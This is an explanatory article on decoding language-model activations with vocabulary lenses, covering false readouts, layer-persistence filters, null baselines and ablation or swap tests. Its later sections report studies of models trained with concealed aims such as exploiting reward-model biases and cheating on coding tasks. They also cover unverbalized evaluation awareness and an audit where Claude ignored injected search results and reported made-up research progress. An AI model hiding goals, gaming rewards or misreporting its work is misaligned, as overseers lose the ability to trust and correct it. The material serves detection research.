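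Networks that represent the same thing can also produce different tokens above the threshold. Tuomi decoded the same distinction in five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The distinction was present in all five, but their top-ten token lists overlapped by only 8%.

### How much of an activation is readable

A share of 1% can still matter, because readable content is a small part of most activations. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 25 J-lens vectors, the vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what a random control set of the same size explained. If 25 vectors shared that 10% equally, each would account for 0.4%.

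The comparison with random directions is essential because some directions in a large vocabulary will always match an activation well by chance. In a model with a width of 4,096, the best 25 of 128,000 random directions would together cover about 9% of a random activation's squared length. Without the comparison, a researcher could mistake this for readable content.

The readable part of an activation can strongly affect the model's output even when it is a small share of the activation. For vectors that represented single concepts, the readable part held about 6% to 7% of the variance. In one experiment, Claude chose an item from a category and then named it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped that item for another, using either the readable or the unreadable part and scaling both changes to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they used the readable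 part and 5% when they used the unreadable part. A filter that required a word to make up a large share of the activation would therefore throw out content that the model uses.

### Correcting for the length of the row

Dividing each logit by the length of the token's row would remove the advantage that put "fried" first. The decoder would then rank tokens by cosine, which measures how closely each row's direction matches the activation's. For the J-lens, the divisor should be the length of the row after multiplication by the average Jacobian, because the lens compares that vector with the activation. Gurnee and colleagues mention cosine as an option for checking a single chosen word.

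Correcting for row length could add unused tokens to the readout as new noise, because their short rows ordinarily keep them out. A researcher would need to remove these tokens first. The correction also makes little sense when the goal is to predict the model's output, because the model uses the rows at their original lengths.

### No measured precision

No published study appears to have measured the precision of an entropy or norm filter on labelled readouts, meaning the share of kept readouts that are correct. A filter can remove most false readouts and still have low precision if correct readouts are rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 readouts correctly name something in the activation. A filter that keeps 80% of those and 10% of the others would keep 400 correct readouts and 950 false ones, for a precision of about 30%.

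The closest studies do not measure whether low entropy and a large norm mark real content. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) compares the logit lens's confidence with the correct answers on a fake-news test where the model chooses A or B. In middle layers, the top token is often an ordinary word instead of either letter. One of the study's two measures uses only the probabilities of the two letters, rescaled to add up to one. If A had a probability of 0.0003 and B had 0.0001, A's confidence would be 75%, even though both letters were very unlikely. The two measures agreed closely on the study's large effects, but both test final answers, not intermediate concepts.

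*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares J-lens readouts with labels. The best word list had a median score of 0.717 across four benchmarks (range 0.516 to 0.821), where guessing scores 0.5. These scores measure how well whole lists of words detect one behaviour, without filtering by entropy or norm. To measure each filter's precision, researchers could apply it to prompts with known intermediate concepts and to matched prompts without them, then count both the false words that pass and the concepts found.

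## Do persistence across layers and survival to late layers mark real content?

Neither persistence across layers nor survival to late layers is good evidence of real content on its own. Keeping only words that stay near the top for many layers does remove many isolated noise tokens, but false tokens also persist because neighbouring layers hold nearly the same vector. A word that survives to the late layers is often just the model's next output.

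### Two filters

A persistence filter keeps a token if it ranks in the top k in at least m consecutive layers. If rank_ℓ(v) is the rank of token v at layer ℓ, the token's run length is

R(v) = the largest number of consecutive layers with rank_ℓ(v) ≤ k

and the filter keeps the token if R(v) ≥ m. A late-survival filter keeps a token that reaches the top k in the middle layers and is still in the top k at some layer past a chosen depth D.

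The table applies both filters to four invented tokens in a 60-layer model, with k = 10, m = 5 and D = 54.

| Token | Layers in the top ten | Run length | Persistence | Late survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vah" | 14 | 1 | removed | removed |
| comma | 5–58 | 54 | kept | kept |
| "Mars" | 35–48 | 14 | kept | removed |
| "red" | 46–60 | 15 | kept | kept |

Both filters remove the fragment but keep the comma, which has the longest run. The late-survival filter also removes "Mars", the only intermediate concept in the table.

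Requiring guesses to survive to late layers removes most early ones. Gupta and colleagues found that nearly all first-layer guesses outside the 100 most common tokens were no longer ranked first by the last layer, compared with about 80% of guesses among the ten most common. The filter therefore removes the most common words least often, and these are also the most likely background tokens. Some of them probably survive by coincidence, since the model's final prediction is often a word such as "the".

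### How long a chance match lasts

A given token has a 10 in 128,000 chance of reaching the top ten at one layer. If the layers were independent tests, its chance of doing so at five layers in a row would be about 3 in 10²¹, and a run of five would seem to rule out chance.

The layers are not separate tests, though, because neighbouring activations are so alike. If the largest GPT-2's growth of about 4.5% per layer comes from updates at right angles to the existing vector, the cosine between neighbouring layers is

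c = 1 / 1.045 ≈ 0.957

The random model then gives the typical length of a false run. A token that ranks first by chance among 128,000 has a score of about 4.3 standard deviations, and the top ten begins at about 3.8. If the updates have nothing to do with the token, its expected score j layers later is

4.3 · c^j

At c = 0.957 this falls to about 3.8 after three layers, so the token has roughly an even chance of still being in the top ten by then. The same calculation applies to earlier layers, so the typical run is about seven layers long, and a filter with m = 5 would keep many tokens that match by chance.

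| Cosine between neighbouring layers | Layers until a chance winner has even odds of being in the top ten |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 1 |
| 0.957 | about 3 |
| 0.98 | 6 to 7 |
| 0.99 | about 13 |

A small change in similarity greatly affects run length, so a value of m that works in one model, or in one part of a model, may be far too low in another.

### Biases last longest

A chance match eventually fades as the updates accumulate, but an error built into the decoder can persist. The logit lens makes one such error by omitting the average update from each later layer. At layer 20 of a 60-layer model, it omits the average updates of 40 layers. At layer 21 it still omits 39 of them, so the error changes little from one layer to the next. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. The logit lens also repeats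 the input token in BLOOM and OPT 125M, and favours "dog" on pictures of cats, through more than half of the layers.

A model's default answer can persist in the same way. Gupta and colleagues had Pythia-6.9B label the sentiment of texts as positive or negative. Both labels reached the top of the tuned-lens readout within roughly the first half of the layers. After that, the model favored "positive" on average until the last layer. A persistence filter would accept "positive" for many negative texts, and its persistence across so many layers would make the reading look especially reliable.

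Persistence also favours words that are easy to predict. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation reach the top of the readout in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives do. A word that reaches the top earlier can stay there for more layers, so using the same value of m for all words will tend to keep "of" and discard names.

### Comparing runs with a null baseline

False tokens also form runs across layers, so a researcher has to compare the length of an observed run with the lengths the same search finds where there is no content. This baseline must keep the similarity between layers. Drawing a new random vector at every layer, or shuffling the layers, would break up the false runs and make almost any observed run look significant.

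One suitable baseline applies the same random rotation Q to the activation at every layer:

h′_ℓ = Q h_ℓ

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the rotated activations are exactly as similar from layer to layer as the originals. It destroys only their relation to the tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used a fixed random rotation of the J-lens vectors as a similar control in their search for attention heads that pass on J-lens content.

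The researcher should subtract each layer's average activation before rotating, because a large constant part would otherwise give the rotated readouts unrealistically long runs. The rotated baseline also removes the decoder's preference for particular tokens, so it can't detect background tokens. To detect those, the researcher needs run lengths for the same words on unrelated texts.

Suppose a researcher searches for 50 words about deception and finds "trick" in the top ten for nine consecutive layers. The researcher then repeats the search on 200 rotated copies and records the longest run of any of the 50 words in each copy. If 30 copies have a run of nine or more, the p-value is 31/201, or about 0.15. The nine-layer run would then be weak evidence, even before checking unrelated texts.

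*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, looks for the intermediate entity from an agent's original reasoning after other agents have proposed a different one. At each layer, it checks whether the entity is in the top 100 and subtracts the result for a control entity. It averages the difference over a band of layers fixed in advance instead of counting runs of layers. If the entity reaches the top 100 in 12 of 20 layers and the control does so in 9, the score is 0.15.

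This score doesn't reward a token just for persisting across layers, because a bias that raises both entities cancels out. The study also averages over many prompts, which provide more independent evidence than neighbouring layers do. The score still depends on a good control, since an entity with a more common name could score higher on every text.

The right band of layers varies between models. Gong and colleagues found that the J-lens's vectors settle into a stable middle regime, which was largely in place by layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B but began around layer 34 in Llama-3.3-70B.

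### Late survival favours the output

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output. A token that survives to that layer is one of the model's most likely next words, which are visible without a lens. *Silent Dissent* leaves out the last layer for this reason. A cutoff a few layers earlier has much the same problem, because the readout there is already turning into the output.

Intermediate concepts often disappear before the final layers, as "Mars" does when "red" replaces it on the planet prompt. In a clearer example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the J-lens readout, 21 reached the top rank first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Separate experiments that replaced activations confirmed that these depths matter for the calculation. A filter that kept only the number ranked first at the end would discard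 both intermediate results.

The same thing happens to content that isn't a step towards the output. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "count to five and introspect deeply", it wrote the numbers while the J-lens showed words such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". In the final few layers, the next number replaced these words. An auditor who ignored words that didn't survive to the late layers would have seen only the counting.

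A larger k makes the filter less strict, because "Mars" can fall to 30th place and still be kept. But it also lets in more background tokens, and no single k will suit every prompt.

### Words that the model suppresses

Late layers can also lower a word's probability because the model has been told not to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracked the logit-lens probability of forbidden words through the 28 layers of a model. The probability was near zero up to layer 21, whether or not the model later obeyed. It then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model failed. When the same prompts were run without the instruction, the probability rose after layer 21 in almost the same way in both groups.

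Requiring late survival would therefore remove the forbidden word in exactly the cases where the model held it back, which may be the cases that interest an auditor most. The depth of the peak also makes the filter sensitive to D, since a cutoff at layer 24 would keep a word that a cutoff at layer 27 might remove.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the model seems to suppress the right answer, in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet at most layers, linear probes could read the correct count from the activation at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy. They could do so even when the model then answered wrongly.

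Some of this information was lost on the way to the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer and where probe accuracy stayed below 80%. To see what happened there, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap

Δ_p = P(answer the model gives) − P(correct answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always answers "1", the gap widened mainly in the last two layers. The final layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points, its MLP added about 8, and the previous layer's MLP added about 4. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP, which added about 7.5 points.

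These figures are hard to interpret because they come only from prompts that the model got wrong, about 100 of them. Suppose that "1", "2" and "3" each have a 20% probability before the last layer, which then raises "1" to 50% and lowers the others to 15%. If the correct answer is 2, the gap between "1" and "2" grows by 35 points, even though the layer lowered "2" no more than "3". The same change would help on words where the answer is 1, but the sample leaves those out. The widening gap could reflect a default answer taking over rather than a mechanism that targets the correct one.

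A separate experiment by Datta and colleagues gives some support for suppression. They copied activations from a prompt the model had answered correctly into a similar prompt with a different answer. Copying activations from most parts of the network helped or made little difference, but copying the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer reduced the preference for the correct answer.

The study also doesn't show a correct word appearing in the readout and then vanishing, because probes, not the readout, found the early count. It shows that the model can hold the right answer at one position while outputting a different number. A filter that keeps only words surviving to late layers would keep the wrong number.

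### Earlier work on overthinking

Researchers had seen late layers make answers worse before. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave older models such as GPT-J a series of example texts with labels, followed by a new text to classify. In some prompts, the labels were consistently wrong. In the early layers, the logit lens was about equally accurate with correct and incorrect labels. The two accuracies then diverged, and accuracy with incorrect labels fell in later layers. In GPT-J, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset.

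They called this overthinking, a term from earlier research on stopping a network before its last layer to save time. Across 14 datasets, switching off every layer of GPT-J after layer 16 raised its accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the examples were wrong, and lowered it only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%, when they were correct. Switching off just the late attention heads worked almost as well, while switching off the late MLPs had little effect. Some of the late heads attend to the earlier examples and copy their false labels.

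Halawi and colleagues also corrected for layers that tend to give one label a higher probability whatever the input. In tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct when the right label's probability was above its median for the dataset. Without such a correction, a layer that always ranked "positive" higher could have looked accurate on positive texts.

The false label that survives in these experiments reflects real content, because the model is about to output it. The earlier, better label may also be real. Late survival only shows which of the two the model eventually outputs.

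### How few predictions settle early

Trajectories still carry information about whether a prediction is right. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) used the tuned lens on 12-layer GPT-2 Small to find the layer where the actual next token first ranked top in the readout, across a sample of 204,800 tokens.

| Depth at which the correct token first ranks first | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Input vector, before any layer | 3.5% |
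| Layer 0 | 6.2% |
| Layers 1–4 | 5.3% |
| Layers 5–7 | 13.3% |
| Layers 8–11 | 18.6% |
| Never | 53.0% |

Only 15% of tokens are right by layer 4. Balogh calls the first correct layer "lock-in", but the table also includes tokens that don't stay correct. About 47% of tokens are right at some layer, while the model's final accuracy is 39%. So at least 8% of tokens were right at some layer but wrong at the end, or about one in six of those that were ever right. A filter that keeps only top tokens that survive to late layers would discard them all. Some will have been lucky early guesses at common words, so the figure doesn't measure how much real content the filter loses.

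Predictions can also take longer to settle for reasons unrelated to whether a readout is real. In preliminary experiments for *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave a model several documents and a question that one of them answered. When the relevant document was in the middle, the correct answer first reached the top rank at a similar depth but took many more layers to stay there. A filter that requires a prediction to persist across consecutive layers could therefore reject the correct answer simply because of the order of the documents.

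### An uncertainty score from trajectories

Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, combined several features of a trajectory into one score. For a model with L layers, the features are:

- monotonicity M, the share of steps between layers at which the token's rank improves;
- entry speed E = (L − the layer at which the token enters the top 100) / L;
- persistence P = the number of layers in the top ten / L.

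The uncertainty score is

U = 1 − (αM + βE + γP)

with weights fitted to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Persistence received by far the most weight, at 0.861. It counts all layers in the top ten, whether or not they are consecutive.

Rathi tested the trajectory score on 32,453 tokens with Qwen3-0.6B, using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one. The trajectory score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's output probability. Where the output probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, however, the trajectory score had an AUROC of only 0.601, compared with 0.837 for the output probability. Rathi therefore recommends combining the two.

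The overall result has a more serious weakness, because the score tracks the rank of the correct next token, not the token the model predicts. If the correct token never enters the top ten, the model's top prediction must be wrong, so the score already contains part of the answer. Nobody could calculate it for text whose next word is unknown. Rathi also fitted the weights on the full set of texts, although this probably matters less because there are only three weights. A fairer test would track the model's predicted token on texts not used to fit the weights.

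### Patterns that do not carry over

LayerLens treats a late rise as a warning. When the correct token climbed only in the last quarter of the layers, the model's final prediction was wrong 86% of the time. DoLa, a method for making models more factual, takes nearly the opposite view. It assumes that factual knowledge enters in later layers, so it favours tokens whose probability has grown since an earlier layer:

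score(x) = log [q_final(x) / q_early(x)]

A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.3 scores 5.7, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.7. For each token it generates, DoLa picks the early layer whose readout differs most from the final output.

The original DoLa study reported results only for first-generation Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same for five models and fell for three, including from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B. These were the best results from a search over layer ranges and other settings, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the failures.

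Da Silva and colleagues then plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low, then began to rise sharply at the same layer. Contrasting with an early layer therefore does little to identify the correct answer. The same problem would affect a filter based on when a token's probability rises, and one tuned on Llama 7B could fail on another model.

### A correct prediction is not a real reading

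These studies test whether a trajectory predicts a correct answer. A false readout is a different kind of error, and the two can come apart in both directions:

| Readout | Correct as a prediction? | What the activation may hold |
|---|---|---|
| "Mars" on the planet prompt | no | the intermediate concept |
| an early "red" from the tuned lens | yes | possibly only that a colour comes next |
| "1" for a word with two of the letter | no | the model's default answer |

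The early "red" stays in first place to the end, so it passes both filters. A score trained to predict correct answers would also rate "red" highly and "Mars" poorly. Someone forecasting the output could accept that, but someone looking for hidden steps would get a list without them.

The order in which words appear may be more useful than how long they last. In Claude's calculation, 21 has to come before 42, and 42 before 49. Three unrelated numbers would appear in the right order one time in six, so a single prompt is weak evidence. Five different calculations would all come out in the right order by chance only once in 7,776 times. The researcher should include calculations whose intermediate results get smaller, such as (9 × 8 − 30) ÷ 6, which gives 72, then 42, then 7. Otherwise, a decoder that just shows small numbers in earlier layers could pass.

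## What confirms that a decoded word is really in the activation?

The most direct way to confirm a decoded word is to change the activation along that word's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as you would expect from the word's meaning. Entropy, norm and persistence can't show this, because they are measured without changing the activation. Interventions have confirmed many readouts in Claude, though they need careful controls. Researchers can also test a decoder on models in which they have planted hidden content. Decoders have found such content, but not reliably enough to detect it in individual prompts.

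### Removing one word and swapping two

A lens gives every token a direction in the residual stream. For the J-lens, the direction of token t is v_t = J_ℓᵀ w_t, where w_t is the token's row in the unembedding. To ablate the token, a researcher removes the activation's component along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is v_t scaled to length 1. The rest of the activation stays the same.

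A swap exchanges two tokens, s and t. The researcher first finds the amounts c_s and c_t of the two directions that together best match the activation, and then exchanges them:

h′ = h + (c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t

If an activation contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap changes it to 1 unit of "spider" and 6 of "ant". If the two directions overlap, measuring each one separately gives the wrong amounts, because each measurement includes part of the other direction. For example, if both directions have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, the separate measurements before the swap would be 6.6 and 4.6 instead of 6 and 1.

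An example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations, its top answer changed from 8 to 6. Neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

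On multihop prompts, ablating the J-lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as ablating the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also produced the predicted answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions in all three models.

The swaps are better evidence than the removals. The J-lens builds its directions from their average effect on later outputs, so removing one may disturb the output more than removing a random direction, even when the activation doesn't contain the concept. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. The J-lens direction of an unrelated word is therefore a fairer control than a random direction.

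### Eleven corrections against none

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used both controls on Minerva-7B, a 32-layer model trained mainly on Italian and English. Their 125 prompts combined 25 facts with five ways of presenting a falsehood. One prompt asked how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. The model answered 29 of the prompts wrongly, but in 25 of those cases the J-lens still ranked the true word in its top ten at some layer between 19 and 29.

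For these 25 prompts, they removed one direction at every position in those layers and had the model answer again.

| Direction removed | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The false word | 22 | 11 |
| The true word | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 7 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| A linear probe for false premises | 3 | 0 |

Two people judged the answers for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the model had corrected itself in the false-word answers. Removing the false word also made three answers worse.

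The difference between 11 and 0 is unlikely to be luck, but the controls are weak because removing a random direction barely changes the activation. In a model of width 4,096, such as Minerva, it removes about 0.02% of the activation's squared length on average. Removing the direction of a word that has a cosine of 0.1 with the activation removes 1%, or about 40 times as much. A fairer control would subtract a random vector of the same length as the component that the real ablation removes. Gurnee and colleagues matched the size of the disturbances in some of their experiments.

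The true-word control could hardly have corrected an answer, because removing the true word's direction makes it hard for the model to say that word. When Davide and Collovà removed it on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the true word disappeared from 99 answers, compared with 3 when they removed a random direction. They argue that the control rules out a general disturbance because it changed 12 answers and corrected none, but the lack of corrections is weak evidence for this. Removing the direction of another word that is strongly present in the activation, such as "inhabitants" in the London question, would be a better test.

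The experiment supports the claim that the false word's direction helps sustain the false answer. It is weaker evidence about the true word, which is the one we needed a decoder to find. Once "London" is removed, the model may work out "Paris" from the rest of the question, whether or not the earlier activation contained it. On a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens also showed several competing painters, so the true name may reach the top ten as one of several names associated with the question.

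The choice of lens made little difference to the ablation. The true word returned in 13 of the 25 answers with the J-lens's direction and in 12 with the logit lens's direction, using a looser count than the table's. This is consistent with the ablation being in later layers, where the two lenses have similar directions.

### When the model simply says the word

An intervention can succeed because of how the researcher chose the direction. The J-lens direction v_t is the average gradient of token t's logit, so adding α units of it changes that logit by approximately

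α (v_t · v_t) = α‖v_t‖²

This is positive for any word and any positive α. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", and Claude answered "Rugby". This shows that the direction works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the original activation contained "Soccer" as a thought.

Ablation has the same problem in reverse. After the direction for the painter's name was ablated, Minerva generated the claim that the Mona Lisa was by "an Italian artist named Italian painter". Davide and Collovà rightly treat this result as a check on their method rather than a discovery about the model.

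Researchers can answer this objection by measuring an effect of the word instead of the word itself, as in the spider example. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that its previous choice, A, had made it happy or sad, then asked it to choose between A and B. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the choice in both cases, although the model wrote only a single letter.

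A swap had an even less direct effect in a poem. Claude completed a couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in its activations, the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed too, which a simple push towards saying "light" would not explain.

The point at which a word appears in the model's reply provides another control. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to a user's message that asked whether Claude could detect an implanted thought. Claude didn't write the word until it reported the thought. If the direction had merely forced Claude to write "lightning", the word would have been more likely to appear in the wrong places too.

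### The same ablation in a model without the content

An ablation can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the decoded content. Repeating the ablation in a model that should lack that content can help test for this.

Gurnee and colleagues did this after training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The training also made the model more honest when nobody asked for a reflection. On a test of whether it would admit to a fabricated software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After the training, the J-lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the model answered.

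Ablating 176 such words in both versions of the model raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. The ablation therefore had an effect only in the model where training had added the content.

A second test, on hidden instructions to deceive, gave a less clear result. Ablating 63 words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. Without the original model for comparison, the whole 0.18 increase would have looked like an effect of the new content.

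### When a concept contains its answer

The directions for a concept and its answer, such as France and Paris, may overlap. Swapping France for China could then also add some of the "Beijing" direction and change the capital the model names, even if the model never used the country as a separate step. Nanda suspected this in Qwen, where on some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept.

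Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the intermediate swap in Claude worked through a hidden piece of the answer. They applied both kinds of swap at different depths. If it did, both should start to work at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. They compared successful trials, so the result doesn't explain the failures.

Another check is to ask several questions about one concept. The researchers made the same France-to-China swap in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match China. A trace of "Beijing" might explain the new capital, but not the new continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101.

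### Why a failed intervention proves little

Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The swap formula may explain this, because it exchanges the amounts of the two concepts. If an activation contains 1.2 units of the original concept and 1 unit of its replacement, each changes by only 0.2. Number words had the weakest presence and swapped poorly. Claude may handle small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may differ from the lens's.

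Ablating a lens direction that is only roughly right can also leave much of a concept behind. Suppose the model's direction for "Mars" has a cosine of 0.7 with the lens's. Ablating the lens's direction leaves 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the concept's original strength. A researcher can compensate by subtracting more, but this also adds more of the lens's error, which may disrupt the model.

Later layers can put a concept back after an edit removes it. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split each vector into a readable part, which 25 J-lens directions could rebuild, and a remainder. Swapping the readable part gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-lens directions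 at their original values, that 28% fell to 6%.

Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from layers that turned it back into readable content. An ablation at a single layer could fail because later layers restore the word in the same way. Researchers should repeat the ablation at every later layer where the word could return. They should also show that the procedure works on a case with a known result, as Davide and Collovà did with their 116 correct answers.

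### Readable but unused

A model can hold information that it doesn't use for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight short passages, each followed by different questions. After a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the question. Claude then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

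But Claude still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readout at similar rates in all these tasks, so its presence there did not show when the model used it.

A researcher might have dismissed "Spanish" as a false readout after testing only the continuation, or concluded that the model needed the word for everything it did in Spanish after asking only for the author. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by testing a word on several tasks, including at least one that requires the model to report the word or reason with it.

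A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When asked for the line length, Claude answered 46, and number words appeared in the readout. Changing the forties to sixties in the activations changed the answer to 65, but the same change did not affect the line breaks.

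Davide and Collovà draw a stronger conclusion from their linear probe. The probe separated true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but removing its direction corrected no answers. They take this as proof that information can be decodable without controlling the output. However, they removed the direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was about 61%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the information at layer 10.

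### Models with planted secrets

Planting hidden content in a model lets researchers test a decoder without changing any activations. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model concealed this aim. At the start of its replies, the J-lens consistently showed "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". The J-lens showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

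Subtracting this model's average readout as a background correction would have removed much of the evidence, because the two words appeared on all kinds of prompts. The right background here comes from a model without the planted aim. Even then, an auditor would have to notice the two words among many ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", without knowing what to look for.

A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the J-lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" for this model, but almost none for a clean model. However, these words were already common when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it. They may therefore reflect a topic that the documents made prominent rather than an intention to deceive.

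### A label for unspoken awareness

A harder test is whether the decoder can tell which prompts trigger a state that the model does not put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B to include a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning in words that it had done so. Researchers can then label each prompt by whether the sign appears. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the sign's rate to below 1% on every dataset in the comparison.

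The researchers then used activations from before the sign appeared to predict whether the model would produce it. The J-lens got its best median score, 0.717, with an extended word list. With Anthropic's original list, it scored 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best linear probe scored 0.661, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, scored 0.632. The researchers conclude that none of these methods detects the awareness reliably.

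Even 0.717 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best word list and position after seeing the results. On one benchmark, each prompt began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973, so the J-lens's score of 0.777 there may partly reflect the prompt's wording.

The label is also imperfect. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that it was reading a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but it had almost no correlation with remarks about someone testing the model's intentions (−0.09). If the trained model recognised a safety test but left out the sign, a lens that correctly showed "test" would be marked wrong.

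The silent-hint test on Qwen2.5-7B had a similar outcome. The J-lens did better than guessing, but did not beat word counting by the margin the tester had set in advance. The two tests suggest that the readout carries some information about hidden states, but not enough to support a conclusion about a single conversation.

### Is planted content too easy to find?

Success on a planted secret may not carry over to behaviour that a model develops by itself. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They varied the training method while keeping the strength of each quirk similar.

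How easily the logit lens, the J-lens and two other tools could find a planted quirk depended strongly on how it was trained into the model. The usual method is a separate round of training at the end. Adding the quirk to the model's normal post-training data instead often made it harder to find, and copying it from another model through example answers often made it harder still. Real unwanted behaviour may be more like these harder cases, so a decoder that finds most planted quirks could still miss many real ones.

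The scoring also favoured the lenses. Szablewski and colleagues measured how much probability the lenses gave to words already known to be relevant, while for the other two tools an investigator had to guess the quirk from the output. A lens could score well without giving an auditor a clear idea of what the model had learned.

False positives need a separate test. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studies small add-on networks that make a model describe its hidden behaviour in sentences. The paper tests seven planted behaviours and one model with nothing planted. An existing method confidently named a wrong behaviour in 59% of all its responses, and the paper's own method did so in 29%. In two cases where the existing method found nothing correct, at least 99% of its responses confidently described behaviours that weren't there.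 These reports are sentences rather than token rankings, but they show the same failure of giving an answer when the method has detected nothing.

Their study also suggests a control for vocabulary lenses. They applied their method to one model at five stages of training. When the model had learned little of its hidden behaviour, at most 8% of the questions produced a correct report. Once it had learned most of that behaviour, more than half did. A decoded word that reflects learned content should likewise become more common as the model learns that content. A word that appears just as often before training probably has another source.

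### Leads and proof in an audit

Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. In one of Anthropic's audits, for example, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported made-up research progress. While Claude was reading the results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". This suggests that Claude took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads.

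Few readers of the transcript would have thought of that explanation, which is why Nanda finds the case impressive. The case is weaker as proof, because the auditors read many positions and layers and came up with the interpretation afterwards. But they could test the explanation by replacing the search results with believable ones and checking whether "injection" disappears from the readout and Claude starts to report what it found.

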